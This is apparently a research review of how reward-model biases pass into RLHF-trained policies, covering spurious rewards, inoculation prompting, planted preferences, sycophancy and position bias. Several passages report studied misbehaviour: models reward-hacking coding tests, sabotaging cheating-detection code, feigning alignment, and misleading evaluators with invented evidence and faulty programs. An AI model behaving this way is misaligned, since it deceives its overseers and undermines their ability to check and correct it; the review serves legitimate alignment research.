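These results depend on the larger judge that rated the policies, a language model that gave its choices without reasoning and so may have favoured policies trained by judges of the same type. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two types of policy, it preferred the story from the policy trained with a less accurate judge in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to be conclusive. The reasoning judges were also trained by a different method, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself made them less useful.

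*R-Align* (2026) reports training the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two language-model judges with similar benchmark accuracy. The policy kept improving under one judge, but under the other its quality collapsed even as its reward rose. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the true reward rose. They also tried versions of accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to affect training. These usually predicted the rise in true reward better, but no version had a correlation with it above 0.4.

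### Which way poor coverage moves the policy

When the training prompts leave out some kinds of question, a policy can end up behaving better than its reward model favours. Suppose the reward model favours correcting users on factual matters but agreeing with them on moral ones, and the training prompts include only factual matters. A policy that learns a general habit of correcting mistakes will also correct users on moral questions, and it will never receive the scores that would have taught it to agree with them there.

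If nearly all the users in the training prompts are right, the policy may learn to agree with everyone, even if the reward model would have favoured corrections on prompts where the user is wrong. A policy that almost never corrects anyone could keep agreeing even if training included those prompts, because it would produce few corrections to reward.

Limited sampling probably protects a policy more from bizarre errors than from learning ordinary ways to win raters' approval. The responses a policy never samples are mostly those to which its base policy assigns very low probability, such as nonsense strings or empty answers. Agreeing with a user is common, so if the reward model favours agreement on the training prompts, the policy will often sample agreement and be rewarded for it.

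How missing prompts affect the policy depends on which answers the reward model would have favoured. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts with a false belief. If a developer's reward model behaves similarly, leaving out all such prompts would remove more cases that reward correcting the user than cases that reward agreeing. The omission could still remove more incentive to agree than to correct if the reward model favoured agreement by larger margins, or if the omitted prompts came mainly from subjects where raters share the user's mistake.

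## What pretraining and the training context add

Two policies can write the same responses, receive the same scores, and still learn different things, because the effect of each update depends on how pretraining shaped the network. Pretraining shapes the reward model too, since it starts out as a language model. The training prompts also matter, because the same policy can learn different things from the same reward under different instructions.

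### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the rest on Meta's Llama. They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, they had used this method on two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

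To test whether the difference was general, the team used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive prompts than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models.

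The same contrast appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models give these words, even before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between a Gemma and a Llama model as an implicit reward, the one that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. They weighted each token by how often the two models would write it. "Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

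The team then trained its own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then held steady from about a third of the way through training. The team also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, and the gap narrowed further as they used more data. They estimate that removing most of the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000. An outside developer's pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

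This is direct evidence about learned reward models, though only about very short answers. Ordinary preference data probably contains few comparisons relevant to whether freedom is greater than love, so it leaves the base model's leaning largely unchanged. On the seasons question, a reward model might likewise keep its base model's habits if its training data contained few mistaken users.

### When the policy and the reward model have different base models

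Christian and colleagues did not train policies against their reward models, but the formula for the tilted policy gives the result under exact optimization. Suppose one base policy answers "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20%, and another does the reverse. Suppose also that one reward model scores "Love" 0.5 higher, and another scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher. With a tilt strength of β = 2, the trained policies would answer "Love" this often:

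| | Reward model favours "Love" | Reward model favours "Freedom" |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy says "Love" 80% of the time | 92% | 60% |
| Base policy says "Love" 20% of the time | 40% | 8% |

Pretraining affects the result twice in the same direction if the policy and the reward model come from the same family, but the two leanings partly cancel if they come from different families. With β = 10, the reward model's leaning would outweigh the policy's in every case, and the two mixed pairings would answer "Love" 3% and 97% of the time. These figures don't depend on what raters think, because the gap in scores comes from the pretrained model underlying the reward model.

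On prompts that training never covered, the policy and the reward model each tend to fall back on their own pretraining, so they have more ways to disagree if their base models differ. If they share a base, they may agree on such prompts even if the policy learned nothing about them from the reward. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of learning when the two come from the same family, and a test for learning should compare the policy with its base.

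### How far on-policy training moves a policy

How much a policy falls back on its pretraining depends on how much training changed it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

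Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning weakened older abilities, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the base policy and the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment that the team could run to completion, and 71% in the language models.

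Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples and lowers the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested two further algorithms to separate these effects, and found that on-policy sampling kept the policy close to the base policy. When they trained only on the policy's own correct answers, the policy stayed about as close as it did with GRPO. When they used bad examples but took all the examples from outside the policy, it drifted as it did with supervised fine-tuning.

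In an idealized case, policy-gradient training provably converges to the policy closest to the base policy in KL divergence among those that always succeed. This holds when the reward is 0 or 1, the set of policies the network can represent is convex (any mixture of two such policies also belongs to it), and some further technical conditions are met. For example, if the base policy writes one correct answer 6% of the time, another 2% and wrong answers 92%, the closest policy that always succeeds writes the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 2.5 nats, compared with 3.9 nats for a policy that earns the same reward by always writing the rarer correct answer.

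The reward in these experiments came from success checks, and the theorem doesn't extend to a learned reward model. Such a model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so without a penalty usually only one policy is optimal, however far it is from the base. Real networks may also violate the theorem's assumption about mixtures. "Close" here means closer to the base than supervised fine-tuning gets, and Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N moves much less than RL for the same gain.

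The effect of on-policy sampling probably does carry over, since a policy trained against a reward model also learns only from responses it already writes. On prompts far from those in training, it should therefore behave much as it did before. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured mostly knowledge and skills, and habits such as agreeing with users may spread more easily.

### Gains from random rewards

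If the policy's pretraining matters this much, a reward that contains no information might still change behaviour in a consistent direction. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO, but replaced the usual answer check with one of several worse rewards. One was assigned by coin flip, another rewarded any response that put something in the final-answer box, and a third rewarded only responses that matched a particular wrong answer.

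For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba specialized in mathematics, all of these raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Filling in the answer box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, improved little under the coin flip and the wrong answers, and some got worse.

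Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a behavior from pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct much more often when they included code. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90% under the coin-flip reward and the other poor rewards. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by about 22 points, because code did not help that model.

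The coin flip is an extreme case of a policy generalizing differently from its grader. The grader's rewards did not depend on whether a response was code or prose, but the trained policy's implicit reward was higher for code.

### Competing explanations

A reward assigned by coin flip raises a response's probability as often as it lowers it, so on average it should have no effect. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the consistent direction of the changes to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can rise in one round to about 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 50% can gain up to 10 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards would therefore favour whatever the model already does often.

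Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. Accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off. They also found gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed.

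Their explanation is that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. But a coin flip also penalizes correct answers as often as it rewards them, as Shao and colleagues had pointed out. The argument therefore helps explain why random rewards do less damage to strong models, but it is weaker as an explanation of why those models improve.

Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems published later. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable. They also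 found much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to a chat format that had lowered the model's initial score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. The experiments used checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, including one from the end of pretraining on general text and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of the next stage, which used more curated and task-focused data.

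The team had each copy write a set of responses, assigned rewards by coin flip, and trained both copies on both sets. Within each comparison, the two copies therefore learned from exactly the same responses with exactly the same rewards. Each figure below is the average change in accuracy over 16 runs, in percentage points:

| Who wrote the responses | Change in the earlier copy | Change in the later copy |
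|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later copy | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later copy gained more from either set, so neither response quality nor chance variation in the rewards can explain the difference between the copies. However, results varied widely between runs, and the effect did not consistently grow with further training. Across twelve copies from the second stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from a 12-point loss to a 27-point gain.

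The policy's starting point also matters when the reward is accurate. When trained with rewards for correct answers, a checkpoint from very early in pretraining improved by 0.4 points on average, while the final pretraining checkpoint improved by 79.5. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Testing the base policy's current behaviour can therefore fail to predict what it will learn from a reward.

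The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and again assigned rewards by coin flip. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% when they removed it. The instruction apparently brought out useful habits that random updates could then strengthen.

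*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes the dispute over clipping, memorization and model strength as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

None of these experiments used a learned reward model. Their main lesson for RLHF is that a change in behaviour during training may not reflect the reward model's preferences. For example, a policy may agree with mistaken users more often after training, even if the reward model did not favour agreement, because training amplified a habit the policy already had. A developer could check by training another copy of the base policy on random scores. If agreement rose from 30% to 50% with the real scores and to 45% with random ones, the reward model's preferences would account for little of the increase. The check would need many runs because random rewards give such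 variable results.

### The same reward under a different prompt

The instruction in Mao and colleagues' experiment changed how well a model learned. Instructions can also change how a model interprets a rewarded behaviour.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) showed a pretrained model how to cheat on coding tasks, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks chosen from Anthropic's real training runs because they allowed such cheating. The reward came from test scripts, which accepted programs that cheated. For example, a program could exit with a signal of success before the tests could fail.

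When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the tests had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about other goals. When the team asked it to help write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to broad ones emergent misalignment. Standard RLHF safety training with chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

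The team repeated the coding stage with a line in the system prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The test scripts still rewarded cheating, and the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The proposed explanation is that pretraining links cheating with other misconduct, so cheating against its developers' wishes makes the model more like the untrustworthy characters in its pretraining text. Permission would reduce this effect because the model would then be following instructions when it cheats.

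Two teams independently developed this technique, called inoculation prompting, using supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) includes a test close to the seasons question. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed a correct answer, and the example responses praised the user and confirmed the answer. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. When the team added a statement to the training prompts that the user's solution was correct, and left it out at test time, the model agreed with mistaken users less often, usually with only a small loss of accuracy on the problems.

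Small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but generally did not reduce agreement with wrong answers.

In another experiment, every program in the training data passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such programs, the trained model hard-coded less and solved more problems properly than a model trained on the same data without the instruction. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the difference between the training and test prompts alone doesn't explain the result.

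### Why permission changes the lesson

In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

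Raising a behaviour from 1% to 99% of responses requires increasing its log-odds by 9.2. If an instruction in the prompt already raises it to 90%, training has to add only 2.4. The instruction supplies the other 6.8, which is lost when the developer removes the instruction. The same should apply to reinforcement learning, where responses that all show the behaviour and earn the same reward produce no update.

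Two results support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could make the comparison. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations.

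Inoculation may partly tie a behaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing the model from learning it. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could still cause broad misbehaviour in inoculated models. One was "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that this instruction reduced misbehaviour in standard tests, but the models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including benign ones. A test that uses only the default prompt can therefore miss what such a model has learned. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when asked.

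These fine-tuning experiments used fixed example answers, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used test scripts. Adding an instruction to the prompt doesn't change the reward from a test script, because the prompt isn't part of the script's input. The technique is harder to apply with a learned reward model, which takes the prompt as input and might score agreement higher once the prompt asks for it. To keep the reward the same, a developer would have to include the instruction in the policy's prompt but leave it out of the reward model's input.

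If that worked, the policy could track goodness more closely than its reward model does. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user on the seasons question, and the policy trains with an instruction to agree with users even when they are wrong. The policy might learn to agree when told to and keep correcting users otherwise. The reward model would still score agreement higher without the instruction.

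### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Context can also make a policy behave worse than its grader would favour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked a model to solve coding problems under a system prompt that encouraged cheating. They discarded every response that cheated, removed the system prompt from the remaining examples, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model then cheated more often than before, even though all the solutions it was fine-tuned on were honest.

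They attribute this to the reasoning that came before the solutions. Under the original prompt, the model had often thought about how to satisfy the tests or whether to cheat, even when it then solved the problem honestly. Fine-tuning taught it to reason this way without being prompted to, and on new problems that reasoning more often led to cheating.

The labels in this experiment came from a filter on finished answers, and the training was supervised. A reward model that scores only the final answer leaves the same gap, because the score also reinforces the reasoning before it. Suppose a policy corrects the user about the seasons after reasoning that this grader probably checks facts. A reward model that favours corrections will score this answer highly, and the update will reinforce both the correction and the reasoning about the grader. On a later question where the policy expects the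 grader to prefer agreement, the same reasoning could lead it to agree, even if the reward model would have scored a correction higher.

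## How much of a reward model's bias reaches the policy

To find out how much of a reward model's bias reaches the policy, researchers have to measure the bias in both the reward model's scores and the policy's behaviour. Few studies do both, and their results look contradictory. In one, the policy seemed to pick up about a fifth of the bias. In another, the reward model only modestly preferred a behaviour, but the trained policy showed it in every response. Much of the contrast comes from differences in what the studies measured and how common the behaviour was before training.

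### A preference planted in the feedback

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) propose a way for outsiders to detect whether a company trains on documents its customers upload. Their idea is to plant an odd preference in the feedback and look for it in the released model. They simulated the whole process with small models. In 1% of the training examples, the document contained a random code, and the query told the model to insert a certain pattern if it saw that code. The pattern was a row of emoji, a run of punctuation or a meaningless string of capitals. Simulated raters normally accepted a good answer 60% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. When the document contained the code, including the pattern raised the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, and leaving it out lowered the chance by 10.

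The team trained reward models on this feedback, then trained policies against them with PPO or GRPO. For each of two datasets, they produced 50 such policies and 50 controls trained without the documents.

The reward model's bias was measured as the change in its score for an answer containing the pattern when the code was added to the document. The code raised the score by 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on a set of meeting summaries. These reward models learned to predict acceptance, so a score increase of 0.48 would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 62%. In the feedback itself, the increase from 60% to 70% acceptance is 0.44 in log-odds. The reward models had therefore learned roughly the whole planted preference.

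The team measured the log-probability of the policy writing the pattern at a fixed point in the answer, again with and without the code. The code raised it by 0.08 on the first dataset and 0.12 on the second, making the pattern about 8% and 13% more likely. Dividing these figures by the reward model's gives 17% and 23%. Chen and colleagues call reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission process".

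Policies varied a lot around these averages. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the controls, the audit caught 67% of the policies trained on question answering and 60% of those trained on summaries, and the rest looked like controls. Capitals produced the largest shift and punctuation the smallest. The shift also fell when fewer examples contained the code, and was close to zero at 0.1%. Neither the choice between PPO and GRPO nor the choice of base model made a significant difference.

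### What the ratio compares

The ratio divides a difference in log-probability by a difference in score, so it depends on the reward model's scale. If a developer doubled every score and halved the tilt strength, exact optimization would produce the same policy, but the ratio would fall by half.

The formula for the tilted policy gives a better benchmark. As long as the pattern stays rare, exact optimization should make the difference in log-probability equal to β times the difference in score. A perfect optimizer would therefore produce a ratio of 100% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 0.2.

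The experiments used much lighter penalties than that. The KL coefficients were 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO, which correspond to tilt strengths of 100 and 25. GRPO also rescales scores within each group, so 25 is only a rough figure. At β = 25, a score difference of 0.48 should raise the log-probability by 12, making the pattern about 160,000 times more likely when the code is present. The actual factor was 1.08. By this standard, the policy received less than 1% of the predicted shift in log-probability, rather than 17%.

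Chen and colleagues say the loss is consistent with the KL penalty keeping the policy close to its base. Because the penalties are this light, I expect other causes to matter more.

Each policy made only one pass through its prompts, of which 1% contained the code, and a policy can learn only from patterns it samples. The training queries also told the policy to insert the pattern, while the test queries did not. As with inoculation prompts, the policy may have learned to follow the instruction more than to respond to the code. The experiment is good evidence that a short training run can fail to transfer most of a reward model's narrow preference to the policy, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning transfers a fixed fraction.

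### A keyword that came with the better answers

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". Some answers were helpful and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while others were unhelpful or harmful and left the word out. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

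In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human labelers produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. Yet GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time.

When two answers had similar content, the reward model trained on these pairs scored the one with the keyword higher 77% of the time. Answers with the keyword scored 5.84 on average, and those without it scored 5.23. PPO then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19% to 100%.

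However, the gap that drove this training was the one among the fine-tuned model's own answers, not the 0.61 gap on matched answers. Its answers with the keyword scored 6.57 on average, and those without it scored −1.91. Most of that 8.5-point difference reflects quality. The covariance result from Shapira and colleagues applies to the policy's own responses, so it predicts that any feature that accompanies the better responses will become more common. The keyword spread as the policy learned to stop writing bad answers.

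In matched pairs of answers, four public reward models scored the version with the keyword higher only 13–30% of the time, yet best-of-N selection with these models still returned more answers with the keyword as N grew. When the link between the keyword and quality was weakened, so that answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 with a reward model trained on the new comparisons raised the keyword's rate from 11% to 33%. When both kinds of answer were about equally good, the rate did not rise.

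To isolate the reward model's own bias, Hahm and colleagues took two ordinary models in which the keyword had no link with quality and trained them against reward models built from the biased comparisons. At the checkpoints whose answers won most often, the keyword's rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, much less than the rise to 100%. Their PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, which is a tilt strength of 1,000. At that strength, exact optimization against a consistent preference for the keyword would put it in nearly every answer, so these policies also fell well short of the exact optimum.

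Attempts to stop the keyword from spreading also held back answer quality. One attempt repeatedly retrained the reward model on answers from the latest policy. By the fifth round the keyword spread much more slowly, because both answers in most pairs now contained it, but answer quality also improved more slowly. Two reward-model designs meant to resist irrelevant features kept the keyword's rate to at most 59% and 67%. Their policies beat the starting model in 64% and 70% of comparisons, while the policy trained with a third design reached a keyword rate of 100% and won more than 90%. It is not yet known whether a link this strong arises without deliberate fine-tuning.

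### Sycophancy and persuasion

In earlier experiments, Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, a bias that nobody had planted. They optimized responses against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Stronger optimization increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They suggest that the results were mixed because agreement is only one of several features the reward model rewards.

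For comparison, the same reward model also scored responses in a dialogue where the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-N selected more truthful responses with these scores than with the ordinary ones. Since the weights were identical, the reward model must already have contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the trained policies' outputs on people. The 7-billion-parameter policies either answered a question about a long passage and argued for the answer, or wrote a program. For the questions, the team used PPO against either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences or a specialized one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated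 how the human evaluators checked code.

The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 points with the specialized one, and the share of programs they approved by 14.3 points. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by about 24 points for questions and 18 for programs. The trained policies defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

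Wen and colleagues did not measure the same bias in the reward models, so their results can't be used to calculate what fraction of it reached the policies. But the policies became better at winning these evaluators' approval without ever training on their verdicts, so whatever the policies learned from the reward carried over to new raters. With more time, the evaluators might have caught more of the errors.

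Neither study shows that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in released models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised them in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned preferences through DPO or a variant of it, so reinforcement learning against a reward model could have a different effect.

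### Removing a bias from the reward model

If a policy gets a bias from its reward model, removing the bias from the reward model should change the policy. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested this by editing the weights of a reward model's final layer. For each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, they found the direction in the hidden state that varies with the attribute and reduced the weights along it. They chose edits that lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by at most 2 percentage points.

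One test set contained pairs in which stylistic features conflicted with people's actual preferences. A reward model built on Mistral-7B picked the preferred answer in 20% of these pairs before editing and 56% afterwards. The team then trained two policies with GRPO, once against the original reward model and once against the edited one, keeping everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses to 100 new prompts:

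| Policy | Training reward | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Quality ratings were slightly higher with the edited reward for Qwen and almost identical for Llama. Because only the reward head changed, the results are fairly direct evidence that part of a reward model's bias reaches the policy. The evidence is stronger for length than for sycophancy, where the differences were four responses for Qwen and eight for Llama.

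The original reward model raised the share of needlessly long answers by 21 percentage points in one policy and by 4 in the other. That difference is uncertain with only 100 prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that the reward model alone determines how much bias reaches the policy. Training with the edited reward left Llama less wordy than it was before training. This might be because the method allows edits that make the reward penalize an attribute instead of just ignoring it.

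### Habits that spread beyond the rewarded cases

A policy can also acquire a bias that its grader doesn't have. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models with GRPO on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. The grader compared the chosen option with the correct one, so every reward for correctness was accurate, and the bias came entirely from the choice of training problems.

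On test problems with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and was 31% accurate. A copy trained on shuffled problems chose A 26% of the time and was 82% accurate. Some models still worked out the right number but chose A anyway. An automated judge found this mismatch in about 66% of the responses from Qwen2.5-3B, although a stricter numerical check found it in 19%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut of choosing A and stayed accurate.

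The habit of choosing A spread to other subjects in some models. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled problems. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer option A regardless of content.

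Further training on shuffled problems only partly removed the habit of choosing A. After 200 more steps, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. The test had only 50 questions, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A similar spread occurred in a commercial system whose reward did have a bias. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasing use of goblin metaphors to the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to give outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than other outputs for the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

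The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal increases in log-odds, so the habit spread almost fully to prompts where the reward never applied. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. These may have reinforced the habit, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain why later models kept it.

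Spread of this kind would also lower the ratio that Chen and colleagues measured. They subtracted the policy's log-probability of writing the pattern without the code from its log-probability with the code, so any increase shared by both cases would cancel out.

### Why the same bias can shrink or grow

Tilt strength determines how much a bias would change the policy under exact optimization, but the trained policy may change much less. How close it gets to the exact optimum depends on how long training lasts and how common the behaviour is at the start. In the earlier simplified policy-gradient calculation, each update changes a behaviour's log-odds by the step size times p(1 − p)g, where p is the behaviour's current rate and g is the score gap.

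Suppose the score gap is 0.5 and the step sizes over a whole run add up to 10. If we ignore the KL penalty, a behaviour that starts at 20% rises to about 41%, and its log-odds increase by 1.0, twice the score gap. For a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, the log-odds increase by 0.005, a hundredth of the gap. The measured transmission ratio would be 200% for the first behaviour and 1% for the second, although the reward model's bias and the amount of training were the same.

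More training would narrow this difference, but slowly. In the same calculation, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% needs about 76 times as much training to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. This fits the experiments reasonably well. The policies barely learned the planted patterns, which were rare and came up in few prompts. The keyword was already in 19% of responses when PPO began, and its link with quality added a much larger gap in scores.

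A feature's correlation with low quality can also counteract the reward model's bias toward it. If flattering answers tend to be vague or wrong in ways the reward model penalizes, they may score lower on average, even if the reward model prefers flattery when answers are otherwise equal. Training would then make flattery less common. A test on matched pairs would detect the preference for flattery but wrongly predict that training would make it more common.

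On the seasons question, these factors make a bias toward agreement easier to pass on to the policy than most biases. The base policy often gives each of the two answers, so the reward model would score both many times if such questions appeared in training. With the score gap of 0.2 and the same amount of training as above, the policy's rate of agreement would rise from 30% to about 40%. A preference for agreeing only with users who mention a particular textbook would have far less effect, because few prompts would mention it.

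## Arguments that the policy is more rater-seeking than the reward model, or less

When a policy learns only some of a reward model's preferences, its behaviour on new prompts depends on what it learned in place of the rest. Some researchers argue that training pushes policies to work out what their grader will reward, which could make a policy seek raters' approval more than the reward model does. Others expect that ordinary habits, or the helpfulness a policy already has, will be enough to earn high scores without this.

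### Policies that earn the same scores

Suppose a developer trains a policy only on questions whose answers raters can check, such as arithmetic and well-known dates, and the reward model always scores the accurate answer higher. A goodness-tracking policy would earn full reward. So would a policy with many local habits, such as working through sums step by step and recalling dates from encyclopedias, but no general aim that connects them. A policy that models its grader, working out which answer the grader favours and writing it, would do just as well. The three give different answers only on prompts unlike those in training:

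| Policy | Question raters can check | Question raters can't check | Prompt that announces a new grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks goodness | Accurate answer | Accurate answer | Accurate answer |
| Has local habits | Accurate answer | Depends on which habit the question triggers | Mostly unchanged |
| Models its grader | Accurate answer | Whatever it believes the grader favours | Whatever the new grader favours |

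The policy with local habits is the hardest to predict. A question about diet might trigger its habit of calculating carefully or its habit of stating facts without qualification, and training did not determine which.

### A policy that learns accuracy

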